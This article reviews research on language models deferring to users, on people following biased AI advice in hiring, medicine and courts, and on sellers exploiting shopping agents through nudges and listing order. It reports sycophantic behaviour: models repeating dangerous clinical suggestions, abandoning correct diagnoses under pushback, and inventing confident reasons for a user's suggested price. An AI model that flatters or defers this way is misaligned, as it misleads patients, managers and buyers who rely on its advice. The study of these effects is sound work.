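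The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians had rated 246 of the misleading next steps for the harm they could do. Of those that could cause death, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning repeated 11%. A doctor sees only one run, so these figures overstate her risk, but GPT-4o repeated 30% of these potentially fatal steps in more than half of its runs. Keeping only the steps that appeared in most runs cut the average across all models from 32.1% to 5.3%, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

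Lopez and colleagues then had the clinician argue with the model's chosen diagnosis. GPT-4o changed its answer every time when the clinician was right and 97% of the time when the clinician was wrong, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with reasoning changed its answer 26 to 28% of the time when the clinician was right and 6 to 7% of the time when the clinician was wrong. Its agreement was informative, but it rejected most correct arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a wrong diagnosis more often when the clinician gave no reasons (74%) than when she gave them (43%), although a claim without reasons should be less persuasive.

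A simple remedy worked fairly well. When the clinician began her message by admitting that she was not confident in her reasoning, the three models tested recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses they had lost because of the misleading list, and they kept the gain from the expert's list. This remedy depends on doctors knowing when they are unsure.

### A suggested price, before and after the answer

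Because a price is a single number, an experiment on pricing can measure how far a model moves toward a user's figure. Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked two models to price a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make, in a market segment where prices ran from $40 to $95 (*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, published by the consultancy Charles River Associates, July 2026). Unaided, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended $63.71 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini $56.97.

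In the first design, the prompt included a price suggested by someone such as an intern, a manager or McKinsey. In the second, the model gave its own price first. The user then asked whether it was sure and stated the suggested price and its source, repeating the suggestion up to four more times in stronger terms if the model did not accept it. For the first design, the table shows how far the average recommendation moved toward the suggested price, as a share of the full distance, calculated from the published averages. For the second, it shows the share of conversations in which the model adopted the exact suggested price.

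| Suggested price | Haiku: distance covered | Haiku: adopted after one challenge | Haiku: after up to five | GPT-5.4 Mini: distance covered | GPT-5.4 Mini: adopted after one challenge | GPT-5.4 Mini: after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2% | 0% | 13% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| $78 (Haiku), $70 (Mini) | 45% | 98% | 100% | 88% | 32% | 68% |
| $100 (Haiku), $90 (Mini) | 15% | 64% | 99% | 54% | 1% | 11% |
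| $160 | 5% | 13% | 83% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Both models gave a suggestion less weight as it became harder to justify, so a fixed s describes neither of them. Which model looked more independent depended on when the suggestion came. GPT-5.4 Mini moved further than Haiku when the suggestion was in the first prompt, but Haiku gave way far more often when the suggestion came after it had committed to an answer. A company that tested only one of these orders could easily choose the wrong model for its staff.

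In one conversation, Haiku first recommended $48, then $160 after hearing that an intern preferred the higher price. It justified the change by moving the shirt into the luxury category. A manager who read only the final answer would see a confident argument for $160 and no sign that the number came from an intern. In this experiment the model's error became the user's error, so nothing compounded as in the caterer's arithmetic. The manager gets her own figure back with reasons attached, and may hold it more firmly.

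A move from $65 to $78 is not clearly a mistake, since the product had no single correct price and a colleague's view is some evidence about the market. It looks like deference because the source hardly mattered. After one challenge, Haiku adopted the $78 price 95% of the time when it came from an intern and almost 100% when it came from McKinsey. The challenge always repeated the suggested price, so we can't tell from the experiment what a bare "Are you sure?" would do. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried Gemini 3 Flash, which showed little sensitivity to the suggested price, but dropped it because its answers were unstable. Results from the two remaining models may therefore make deference look more universal than it is.

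### Wrong answers and bad reasoning

The patients, doctors and managers in these experiments all proposed a specific answer. Users can also reason badly without proposing one, and this seems to affect models less. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models for nine biases in their decisions. The questions came with nothing before them, after a neutral message from the user, or after a user message that showed one of the nine biases. The full set of 24,300 biased messages covered every pairing of a user's bias with a model's.

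The biased message raised the average bias score above its level with no message in six of the eight models, by 0.022 to 0.051 on a scale whose maximum is 1. Most of the increase came from having any message. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. Compared with the neutral message, the biased one significantly lowered the score in five models and significantly raised it only in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models did not anchor more after a message from a user who anchored than after messages from users with other biases. But the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take, generally grew stronger after a biased message, whichever bias the message showed.

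Models probably become more cautious when a message is obviously biased, but not when it contains a plausible wrong answer. These results give some reason to doubt that biases spread from user to model, but they don't prove that this never happens, because the models date from 2024, they answered with a single letter, and the scores ignore the direction of the bias.

Real users supply both wrong answers and bad reasoning. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. Each additional wrong item in a person's first ranking was associated with 0.26 more wrong items in the model's advice. This is the closest thing to a measurement of s among real users, but GPT-4o never ranked the items alone, and a hard scenario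 could have caused errors in both lists. People's final rankings were worse when the advice repeated more of their errors. Training people to ask for criticism and leave out their assumptions did not reduce the repetition, although GPT-4o became less likely to put the wrong items in the same positions as the person had.

Deference need not do that much harm. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found their chatbot 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and 54 other models were about as one-sided on average. Yet the chatbot's advice moved people's choices away from their leanings overall, though a version prompted to be more sycophantic did so less. Advice that leans toward the user still helps if it is closer to the truth than the user is. In the caterer's arithmetic, this happens when m is less than (1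 − s)h.

The simplest protection is to get the model's answer before it has read the user's. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that give way easily. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a stricter version for decisions that are either right or wrong, in which a person and a model answer separately and a second person decides when they disagree. If each person is right 70% of the time, the model 80%, and their errors are unrelated, the accuracy is

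0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.83

If the model reads the first person's answer and always agrees with it, there are no disagreements to settle, and the accuracy is 70%.

### One model for a whole organisation

Suppose a company employs a hundred caterers like her, each handling one wedding, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 guests. Some order too much food and others too little, so the company's total is typically within 100 guests of the true figure (10 × √100 = 100).

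Now all the caterers consult the same model, which overestimates by 6 guests, and give its advice a weight of 0.5. Each caterer's error becomes 0.5h + 3, where h is the error of their own estimate. The typical error on a single wedding falls from 10 to √(25 + 9) = 5.8, so each caterer can reasonably say that the model helps. But the 3 extra guests are added at every wedding, so they don't cancel. Over every hundred weddings, the company now orders for about 300 guests too many.

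Deference makes this worse. With s at 0.6, each error becomes 0.8h + 3. The typical error on a single wedding rises to 8.5, which undoes most of the improvement, and the company still orders for 300 guests too many.

How much the total error matters depends on who bears the errors. A company that buys the food for every wedding cares about the total. A couple whose food runs out gains nothing from the surplus at somebody else's wedding, so a smaller typical error is better for them. The same is true of a patient or a defendant. The scale argument is therefore strongest where the errors add up for one organization, such as a retailer setting prices or a bank making loans.

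It also assumes that people's errors differ, but they often don't. The legal professionals who threw the dice shifted their judgments toward the number they threw, and Odean's investors as a group held on to losing investments. If all the caterers overestimated by 10, their errors would not cancel, and an independent model that overestimated by 6 would reduce the company's excess from 1,000 guests to 800.

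Cohen and Hage-Youssef add that a model's fluent justifications hide a weakness for authority that people can see in a human adviser. A company can at least correct a repeated error by measuring it on past weddings and subtracting 6 from every estimate, which it could not do for a hundred caterers who are wrong in different ways. But the correction works only while the error stays the same, and Haiku's price for one T-shirt depended on what the last person to write had suggested.

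## What people do with biased advice

Employers, hospitals and courts often respond to worries about biased models by keeping a person in charge of decisions. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without a person's review. A reviewer can prevent harm from a biased recommendation by overruling the model, but only if they notice the error and act on their own judgment.

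### Reviewers of biased shortlists

Wilson and colleagues had 528 adults in the United States screen resumes for 16 occupations, half of them well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper. For each occupation, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, as signalled by the names and student societies on their resumes. Other raters had judged these four candidates' work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

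Participants first chose without advice and then screened three more sets of candidates with recommendations they believed came from an AI system. Wilson and colleagues generated these recommendations themselves to control the bias. In the balanced version, the system recommended one White and one non-White candidate. In the moderate version, it favoured one group about three quarters of the time, roughly the rate at which three real language models had favoured White candidates in a simulated screening. In the severe version, it recommended candidates from only one group.

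Anyone who picks three of the four qualified candidates must pick a majority from one group. The table shows how often that majority was White in the recommendations and in people's choices. The figures for people's choices are estimates from a statistical model.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: choices | Poorly paid jobs: advice | Poorly paid jobs: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
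| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, favouring White | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, favouring non-White | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Only White | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Only non-White | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the bias was moderate, Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between participants' choices and the recommendations. Participants resisted only severe bias, and even then their choices differed from the recommendations by at most 15 points.

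The 90% figure is the share of shortlists with a White majority, and the gap between individual candidates is smaller. If the share is 90.4%, each White candidate gets an interview 95% of the time and each non-White candidate 55% of the time. Without advice, candidates in both groups had about a 75% chance.

The qualified candidates were equally good, so following the advice was not foolish in any single case. The participants were online volunteers, not professional recruiters, and they picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original trials, which suggests haste. Wilson and colleagues dropped those trials, along with others affected by an error in the recommendation rates, leaving 1,526 of 2,300. But participants' hiring experience did not help predict their choices, and even those who called the advice poor were 44.6% less likely to choose a White majority for well-paid jobs when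 the system recommended only non-White candidates.

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. The test measures how quickly people link race with status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking it first raised the selection of candidates who defied the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

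### Doctors and planted errors

A trained reader has a better chance of catching a wrong diagnosis, because the evidence against it is in the case. Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the original recommendations. For the other half, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the recommendations for three vignettes. MedPath, a trial register, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

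Physicians with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The share of correct first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 points lower with the flawed recommendations. Only three of the six vignettes contained errors, so the loss in diagnostic reasoning on those three was probably about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger for physicians who read the advice.

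This gap reflects more than automation bias. The comparison group had good advice, so a physician who sensibly ignored the flawed recommendations would also have scored lower than that group. A third group without advice would have separated the harm of bad advice from the missing benefit of good advice. The recommendations were also wrong in half the cases, far more often than a strong model's would be. If one in ten were wrong and physicians reacted the same way, the average loss would be about 3 points.

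Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the product did not exist, so the results measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

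Doctors can also get almost no benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians worked through similar vignettes. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

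A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), tested a way to reduce automation bias. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also received a nudge. They first read how accurate ChatGPT was on medical benchmarks, then saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light beside each recommendation, both based on the average assessment of three models from different families.

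Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight or substantial. The trial did not test the nudge's two parts separately, but the rating for each case probably helped more than the benchmark figure. The benchmark figure describes ChatGPT's ordinary performance, whereas half of the recommendations in this trial were wrong, so a physician who relied on a high figure would have trusted the flawed recommendations more.

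The result may not fully apply to mistakes that models make on their own. The researchers inserted the errors in the study, so nothing suggests that the three checking models were prone to them. A case that misleads ChatGPT may also mislead the other models, and the light would then be green next to a wrong diagnosis.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary care, found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot. It compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A program did little better than chance at telling the two kinds of notes apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This suggests that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error, because the trial did not deliberately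 introduce any.

### Biases that last after the advice

The physicians' scores measure only how they handled the cases in front of them, but advice can also change the judgments people make on their own. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In one experiment, people judged whether arrays of faces looked more happy or more sad on the whole, and they leaned slightly toward sad. An AI system trained on their answers exaggerated this tendency. New participants then judged each array, saw the system's answer and could change their own. Over time, their initial answers also moved toward sad. In the caterer's arithmetic from the previous section, this means that her own error, h, grows from one wedding to the next, even when she makes her estimate before consulting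 the model.

Interacting with the AI system amplified people's biases significantly more than interacting with other people did, and participants were often unaware of how much the system had influenced them. The Debrief reports that the answers influenced them less when the researchers said they came from another person, presumably because participants expected an AI system to be more accurate. An accurate system, however, improved people's judgments.

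These experiments are the best evidence that a bias can spread from a machine to its user and stay there. But most of the tasks were simple and repetitive, and the system in the faces experiment was an image classifier that gave no reasons. A language model that explains its advice might have more influence, or its explanations might make it easier for people to disagree.

### Advice that corrects people

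People can also learn something true from a model. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) ran three preregistered experiments on common financial misconceptions, the kind that lead investors to sell in a panic or avoid stocks. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from −100 to 100. They then talked with a model about the misconception they held most strongly and about a neutral statement with no correct answer.

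Agreement with the misconception fell about 30 points more than agreement with the neutral statement, or 17.7 points more after adjusting for how strongly people had held each belief. The change lasted at least ten days. Beliefs moved toward zero, so most people ended up unsure rather than convinced of the opposite.

In the second experiment, talking to a model told to correct the participant's misconception lowered agreement with it by 49 points compared with an unrelated task. Talking to a model told only to discuss the misconception made no difference on average. However, 27.6% of participants who had this open discussion moved at least five points further into their misconception, compared with about 20% of those who wrote out their reasons for the belief without a model and 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task.

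A likely cause is that GPT-4o did not consistently reject misconceptions. When Ross and colleagues asked it five times about each of ten common misconceptions, it agreed with some on average and gave mixed answers on others. A person in the open discussion could have talked to a model that supported the misconception.

In the third experiment, all the models tried to correct the misconception, but their arguments differed in difficulty. Arguments that suited the person's financial knowledge lowered agreement with the misconception by 54 points. Arguments that were too simple lowered it by 29 points less, and participants found them less convincing. Arguments that were too advanced worked about as well as those at the right level.

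The corrections are large, but the researchers knew which beliefs were wrong and told the model to argue against them. An ordinary user who asks whether to sell after prices fall gets something closer to the open discussion. Ross and colleagues also measured beliefs, not trades, so it is unknown whether anyone invested differently. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot is closer to ordinary use, and overall it still moved people's choices away from their initial leanings.

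The largest trial of a model in real work took place in Pakistan's courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the national total, to three groups. One received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course.

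Judges who received the specific training used the tool about four times as much as those who took the general course. Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases, with a gain of about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly and the quality of written opinions rose slightly. There was little evidence that the language about gender or religion in the opinions became more biased.

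This null result counts against the fear that a model's biases automatically pass into its users' judgments. It is weaker evidence that judges corrected JudgeGPT. Mehmood and colleagues planted no errors, and an appeal rate can miss a mistake that the judge and JudgeGPT share, because the losing party may not notice it either. The trial also didn't test whether JudgeGPT made judges less likely to anchor on a prosecutor's demand, as legal professionals did in the dice experiment. None of the experiments in this section measured whether a model's advice reduces anchoring or framing effects in people.

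### Accurate advice that misleads

Advice can be accurate and still lead its reader to a worse decision. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, call this rhetorical misalignment. It occurs when a model presents information in a form that leaves the reader worse off than a rational reader of the same information would be. They measure the damage in expected payoffs:

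value lost = payoff of a rational reader − payoff of the actual reader

Suppose a treatment is worth 10 to a patient if it works and −10 if it fails, and going untreated is worth 0. A model correctly estimates a 60% chance of success. The expected payoff of treatment is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so a rational doctor treats the patient. If the model's summary emphasizes the failures and the doctor decides against treatment, the expected payoff falls from 2 to 0, even though every statement in the summary is true.

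A weakness of the definition is that a doctor who never reads the summary would also get 0, which the formula counts as the same loss. To attribute the loss to the wording, an experimenter needs two equivalent versions of the summary, and Cheng and colleagues' example doesn't quite provide them. They contrast "70% of patients improve" with "30% of patients experience adverse effects" and treat the two as identical data, but a patient can improve and also have an adverse effect.

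In one experiment, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the United States medical licensing examination, then read an analysis by one of eight models and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. With GPT-5.1, participants changed from wrong to right in 25.6% of trials and from right to wrong in 2.4%. The rate of right-to-wrong changes averaged 2.81% across the models, from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small open model.

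Some of the harmful changes followed a wrong answer from the model. In 19 cases, probably more than half of all the harmful changes, the model's answer was correct and the participant still moved from the right answer to a wrong one. One participant had correctly judged that a patient's earwax needed no treatment because the patient heard well, but switched after the model's analysis mentioned that wax might contribute to undiagnosed hearing loss.

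That example fits loss aversion, since the analysis made one possible harm vivid. But the experiment had no control group that reconsidered their answers without reading anything, and some people in such a group would have changed their minds too. Participants also explained their changes after learning the correct answers, which may have influenced their explanations. Cheng and colleagues found signs of authority bias in 58.9% of the explanations they coded, but GPT-5.1 was right 87% of the time, and deferring to such a model is mostly sensible for someone who is right less than half the time.

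An experiment with 101 radiologists gives firmer evidence that presentation matters, because it compared formats directly. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, each radiologist reviewed 20 real cases that included a scan. Step-by-step explanations improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow incorrect advice. The formats also differ in content, so the advantage of step-by-step explanations may come partly from the extra information they contain.

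### Why people catch some errors and miss others

One precaution is to have people decide before they read the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026) with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group read the model's analysis first, while the other wrote down a diagnosis, then read the analysis and could revise. Physicians scored 85% when they read the analysis first and 82% when they wrote a diagnosis first, compared with 75% when they used only conventional resources.

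The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9% better. This makes sense because the model alone scored 87%, and anchoring on good advice helps. If the advice were deliberately wrong, physicians who saw it first could do worse than those who answered first. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, radiologists saw suggestions while rating mammograms and did very badly when the suggestions were wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants had already committed to an answer and rarely gave up a correct one. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the results suggest that people who answer first do slightly worse when the model is right and better when it is wrong.

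A physician who answers first can also influence the model's answer. Everett and colleagues' system was supposed to analyse each case independently, but in the second-opinion group it could read the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the physician answered first and 3% when the model did. Physicians can avoid this by not showing the model their written answer at first, as Lopez and colleagues recommend.

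The visibility of the error matters at least as much. HR Dive quotes Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, as saying that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious. In hiring, a moderate bias can't be obvious to someone who reads one shortlist at a time, because each shortlist is reasonable and the bias shows only across many of them. Suppose a manager examines 20 shortlists and suspects bias if 15 or more have a White majority, which would happen only 2% of the time without bias. A process that produces a White majority 75% of the time, as in the experiment, would go undetected in 38% of such checks. A model's preference for the first-listed candidate is even harder to see, since the reviewer may not know the order in which the model read the resumes.

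Mehmood and colleagues' training worked partly by shifting judges toward tasks where they could more easily spot JudgeGPT's errors. Trained judges asked it for more text improvement and summaries, which they could compare with the original, and asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, where detecting a false answer takes research.

Telling people a model's overall accuracy has a less certain effect. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and learns that the model is right 90% of the time. On those figures alone, she does best by always following it. Overruling it helps only if she can identify the cases it gets wrong, and the overall figure doesn't help her do that. The physicians in the nudge trial had a rating for each case, which they could use to decide which cases to check more closely.

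### The European rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human review for systems that it classes as high-risk. *BiasLab* (2026) notes that these include systems for recruitment and for filtering and evaluating candidates. Article 14 requires a provider to build such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias. The article mentions in particular systems that give people recommendations for their decisions. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

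These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply them to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and the courts, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

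The experiments give little evidence that knowing a model can be wrong is enough to protect people from its bad advice. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had spent 20 hours learning to question a model's output and still did much worse when the advice was flawed. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Participants in all of these experiments were free to reject the advice, so that freedom was not enough protection either.

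The evidence better supports Article 14's provisions on understanding a system and interpreting its output, provided that the help is specific. The traffic lights improved physicians' reasoning about particular cases, and the training on JudgeGPT changed what judges used it for. But Article 14 is mainly about people who oversee a system in use. A recruiter who reads every shortlist carefully could comply with it and still pass on a moderate racial bias. To find that bias, an employer has to count who gets through over hundreds of decisions and rerun the same resumes with the names changed.

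## How sellers and other parties can exploit predictable biases

The people in the last section had nothing to gain from the models' errors. A seller does if the customer uses a shopping agent, which is a language model that compares products and recommends or buys one. Suppose someone asks such an agent for headphones, and it finds two pairs with the same price, rating and specifications. One seller has added "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" to the description. That seller can exploit the agent if four things are true:

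1. The agent's response to the sentence is predictable.
2. The seller gains from the changed choice.
3. The seller controls part of what the agent reads.
4. Neither the agent nor the buyer notices and corrects the influence.

The argument also applies to a website that sets the order of its listings, a scientist whose paper a model reviews, and a litigant who opens with a high demand. Prompt injection is a separate problem, because the attacker hides instructions for the model instead of changing how an option looks.

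### How predictable the agents are

A nudge, such as a preselected default, steers a choice by changing how the options are presented without adding or removing any. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, compared how people and eight models responded to nudges in a game where players chose a basket of prizes. Players knew the value of each kind of prize but had to give up 2 points to reveal how many of one kind a basket contained.

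In some rounds, the game offered the basket with the most prizes in total as a default. People chose this basket 51% of the time when it was not the default and 88% when it was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded about as strongly as people, but GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took the default every time. This was mostly sensible, because the default was often good and taking it avoided the penalty for looking. GPT-4o's average score rose from 163 to 180 points with the default.

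Suggestions did more damage. When the game recommended a randomly chosen basket at the start of a round and revealed its most plentiful prize, people took that basket 37% of the time, while the models took it 62 to 99% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro earned about as much as people when the game made no suggestions, but less when it did. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini were less likely than people to switch to a basket that the game suggested after they had chosen.

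*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested nudges in a simulated online shop. Its software, ABxLab, changes a web page before the agent reads it. Agents built on 17 models chose between two similar products, and ABxLab added a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" to one page, the other or neither. Thirty people chose from the same 50 pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

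| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | 49 | 34 | 31 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | – |

Preferring the cheaper or higher-rated product is not a bias. Being swayed by nudges is harder to defend, although one of the ten nudges was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is a real saving. GPT-5 looks fairly resistant to nudges unless the two products have the same rating and price, so a seller gains most from them where products are hard to tell apart. The human figures are rough, because only people's response to nudges was statistically significant.

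Language models can respond to marketing predictably but differently from people. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) gave six models lists of ten invented products and asked for suggestions 100 times. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite one description to include a persuasive device and paraphrase the other nine so that the rewritten one would not stand out. Claims of popularity usually made a product more visible. They significantly changed how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended eight of the ten cameras, with an average increase of 22 points. Presenting a camera as exclusive lowered the rate for all ten, by 45 points on average. Scarcity claims also tended to lower it. One passage of the paper lists exclusivity and scarcity among the helpful devices, but the abstract and the detailed results show the reverse. A seller who relied on a marketing textbook without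 testing the model first could therefore lose sales.

### What a sentence is worth

The ABxLab figures show how often a nudge changes a choice, but not how much more the buyer would pay because of it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, published in October, measured this in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent. In the simplest model of the choice,

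price-equivalent = pull of the sentence / sensitivity to price

Each product had the sentence equally often and came first equally often. The table shows the price-equivalents for headphones as a percentage of the price. In the "keep it" column, the rival product's description included "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The last column shows how often a model chose the more expensive of two products that were identical except for a 10% difference in price.

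| Model | "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" | "Recommended by audio experts" | "Only a few left in stock" | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | Chose the 10% dearer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 22.3 | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 7.6 | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8 | 4.0 | 0 | 9.3 | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
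| Nova Micro | over 110 | 1.9 | 1.2 | over 110 | 44% |

A sales message can sway a model's choice between equally priced products without making it accept a higher price. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the sentence "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but it stopped choosing that product once it cost slightly more. Nova Micro's very high figures mostly reflect its insensitivity to price, so the table can't rank the models by how easily sales messages sway them.

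With the sentence about 10,000 customers, a seller can charge about $17 more for $130 headphones and still win half the sales when GPT-4o chooses. Suppose the headphones cost the seller $90 and 100 buyers have GPT-4o choose for them. Without the sentence, two sellers charging $130 split the sales, and each earns 50 × $40 = $2,000. If one seller adds the sentence and keeps the same price, it wins every sale and earns 100 × $40 = $4,000. At the higher price, it earns about 50 × $57 = $2,850. Keeping the price near $130 is therefore more profitable, and the rival then bears most of the loss. Buyers lose if the seller raises the price by a few dollars or adds the sentence to a worse product.

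Sellers' actual gains vary a lot. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite a product's description using data on competitors' sales. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in 25% of the experiments. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent, which is considerable in a market of eight products.

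Agents that negotiate can also lose money through anchoring. Takenami and colleagues simulated price negotiations between models, and Buecheler and colleagues report that sellers instructed to anchor obtained higher final prices. A seller's opening price deserves some weight but not full trust. Response speed can matter too. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from Microsoft researchers, agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, reports that this gave fast responses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

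### Who controls what the agent reads

A seller usually controls the product description but cannot change the customer ratings, and changing the price costs money. The website that lists the products controls more, including their order, badges and any default, which gives it an advantage that sellers cannot get by rewriting a description.

Allouah and colleagues measured this advantage by showing agents eight products in two rows of four and shuffling their positions, prices, ratings and badges. Their estimates imply that, among otherwise identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose from the top row 77% of the time, GPT-4.1 74% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 59%. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth. Strong position effects remained when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, so they do not depend on image processing.

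The order of options can matter as much in shopping as in screening job candidates, and a website can sell the first position. Buecheler and colleagues estimated what it was worth for a product to be listed first of two, with no persuasive sentence added. The position was worth at most 3.2% of the product's price with the price-sensitive models, 14% with GPT-4o mini, and over 80% with the two models that largely ignored price.

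People who submit work to a model also control part of what it reads. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that when models reviewed academic papers, adding a prestigious affiliation, such as Google DeepMind or MIT, lowered their accuracy, by as much as 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. An affiliation may be weak evidence of a paper's quality, but here it led the models away from the better paper.

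### Whether reasoning protects the buyer

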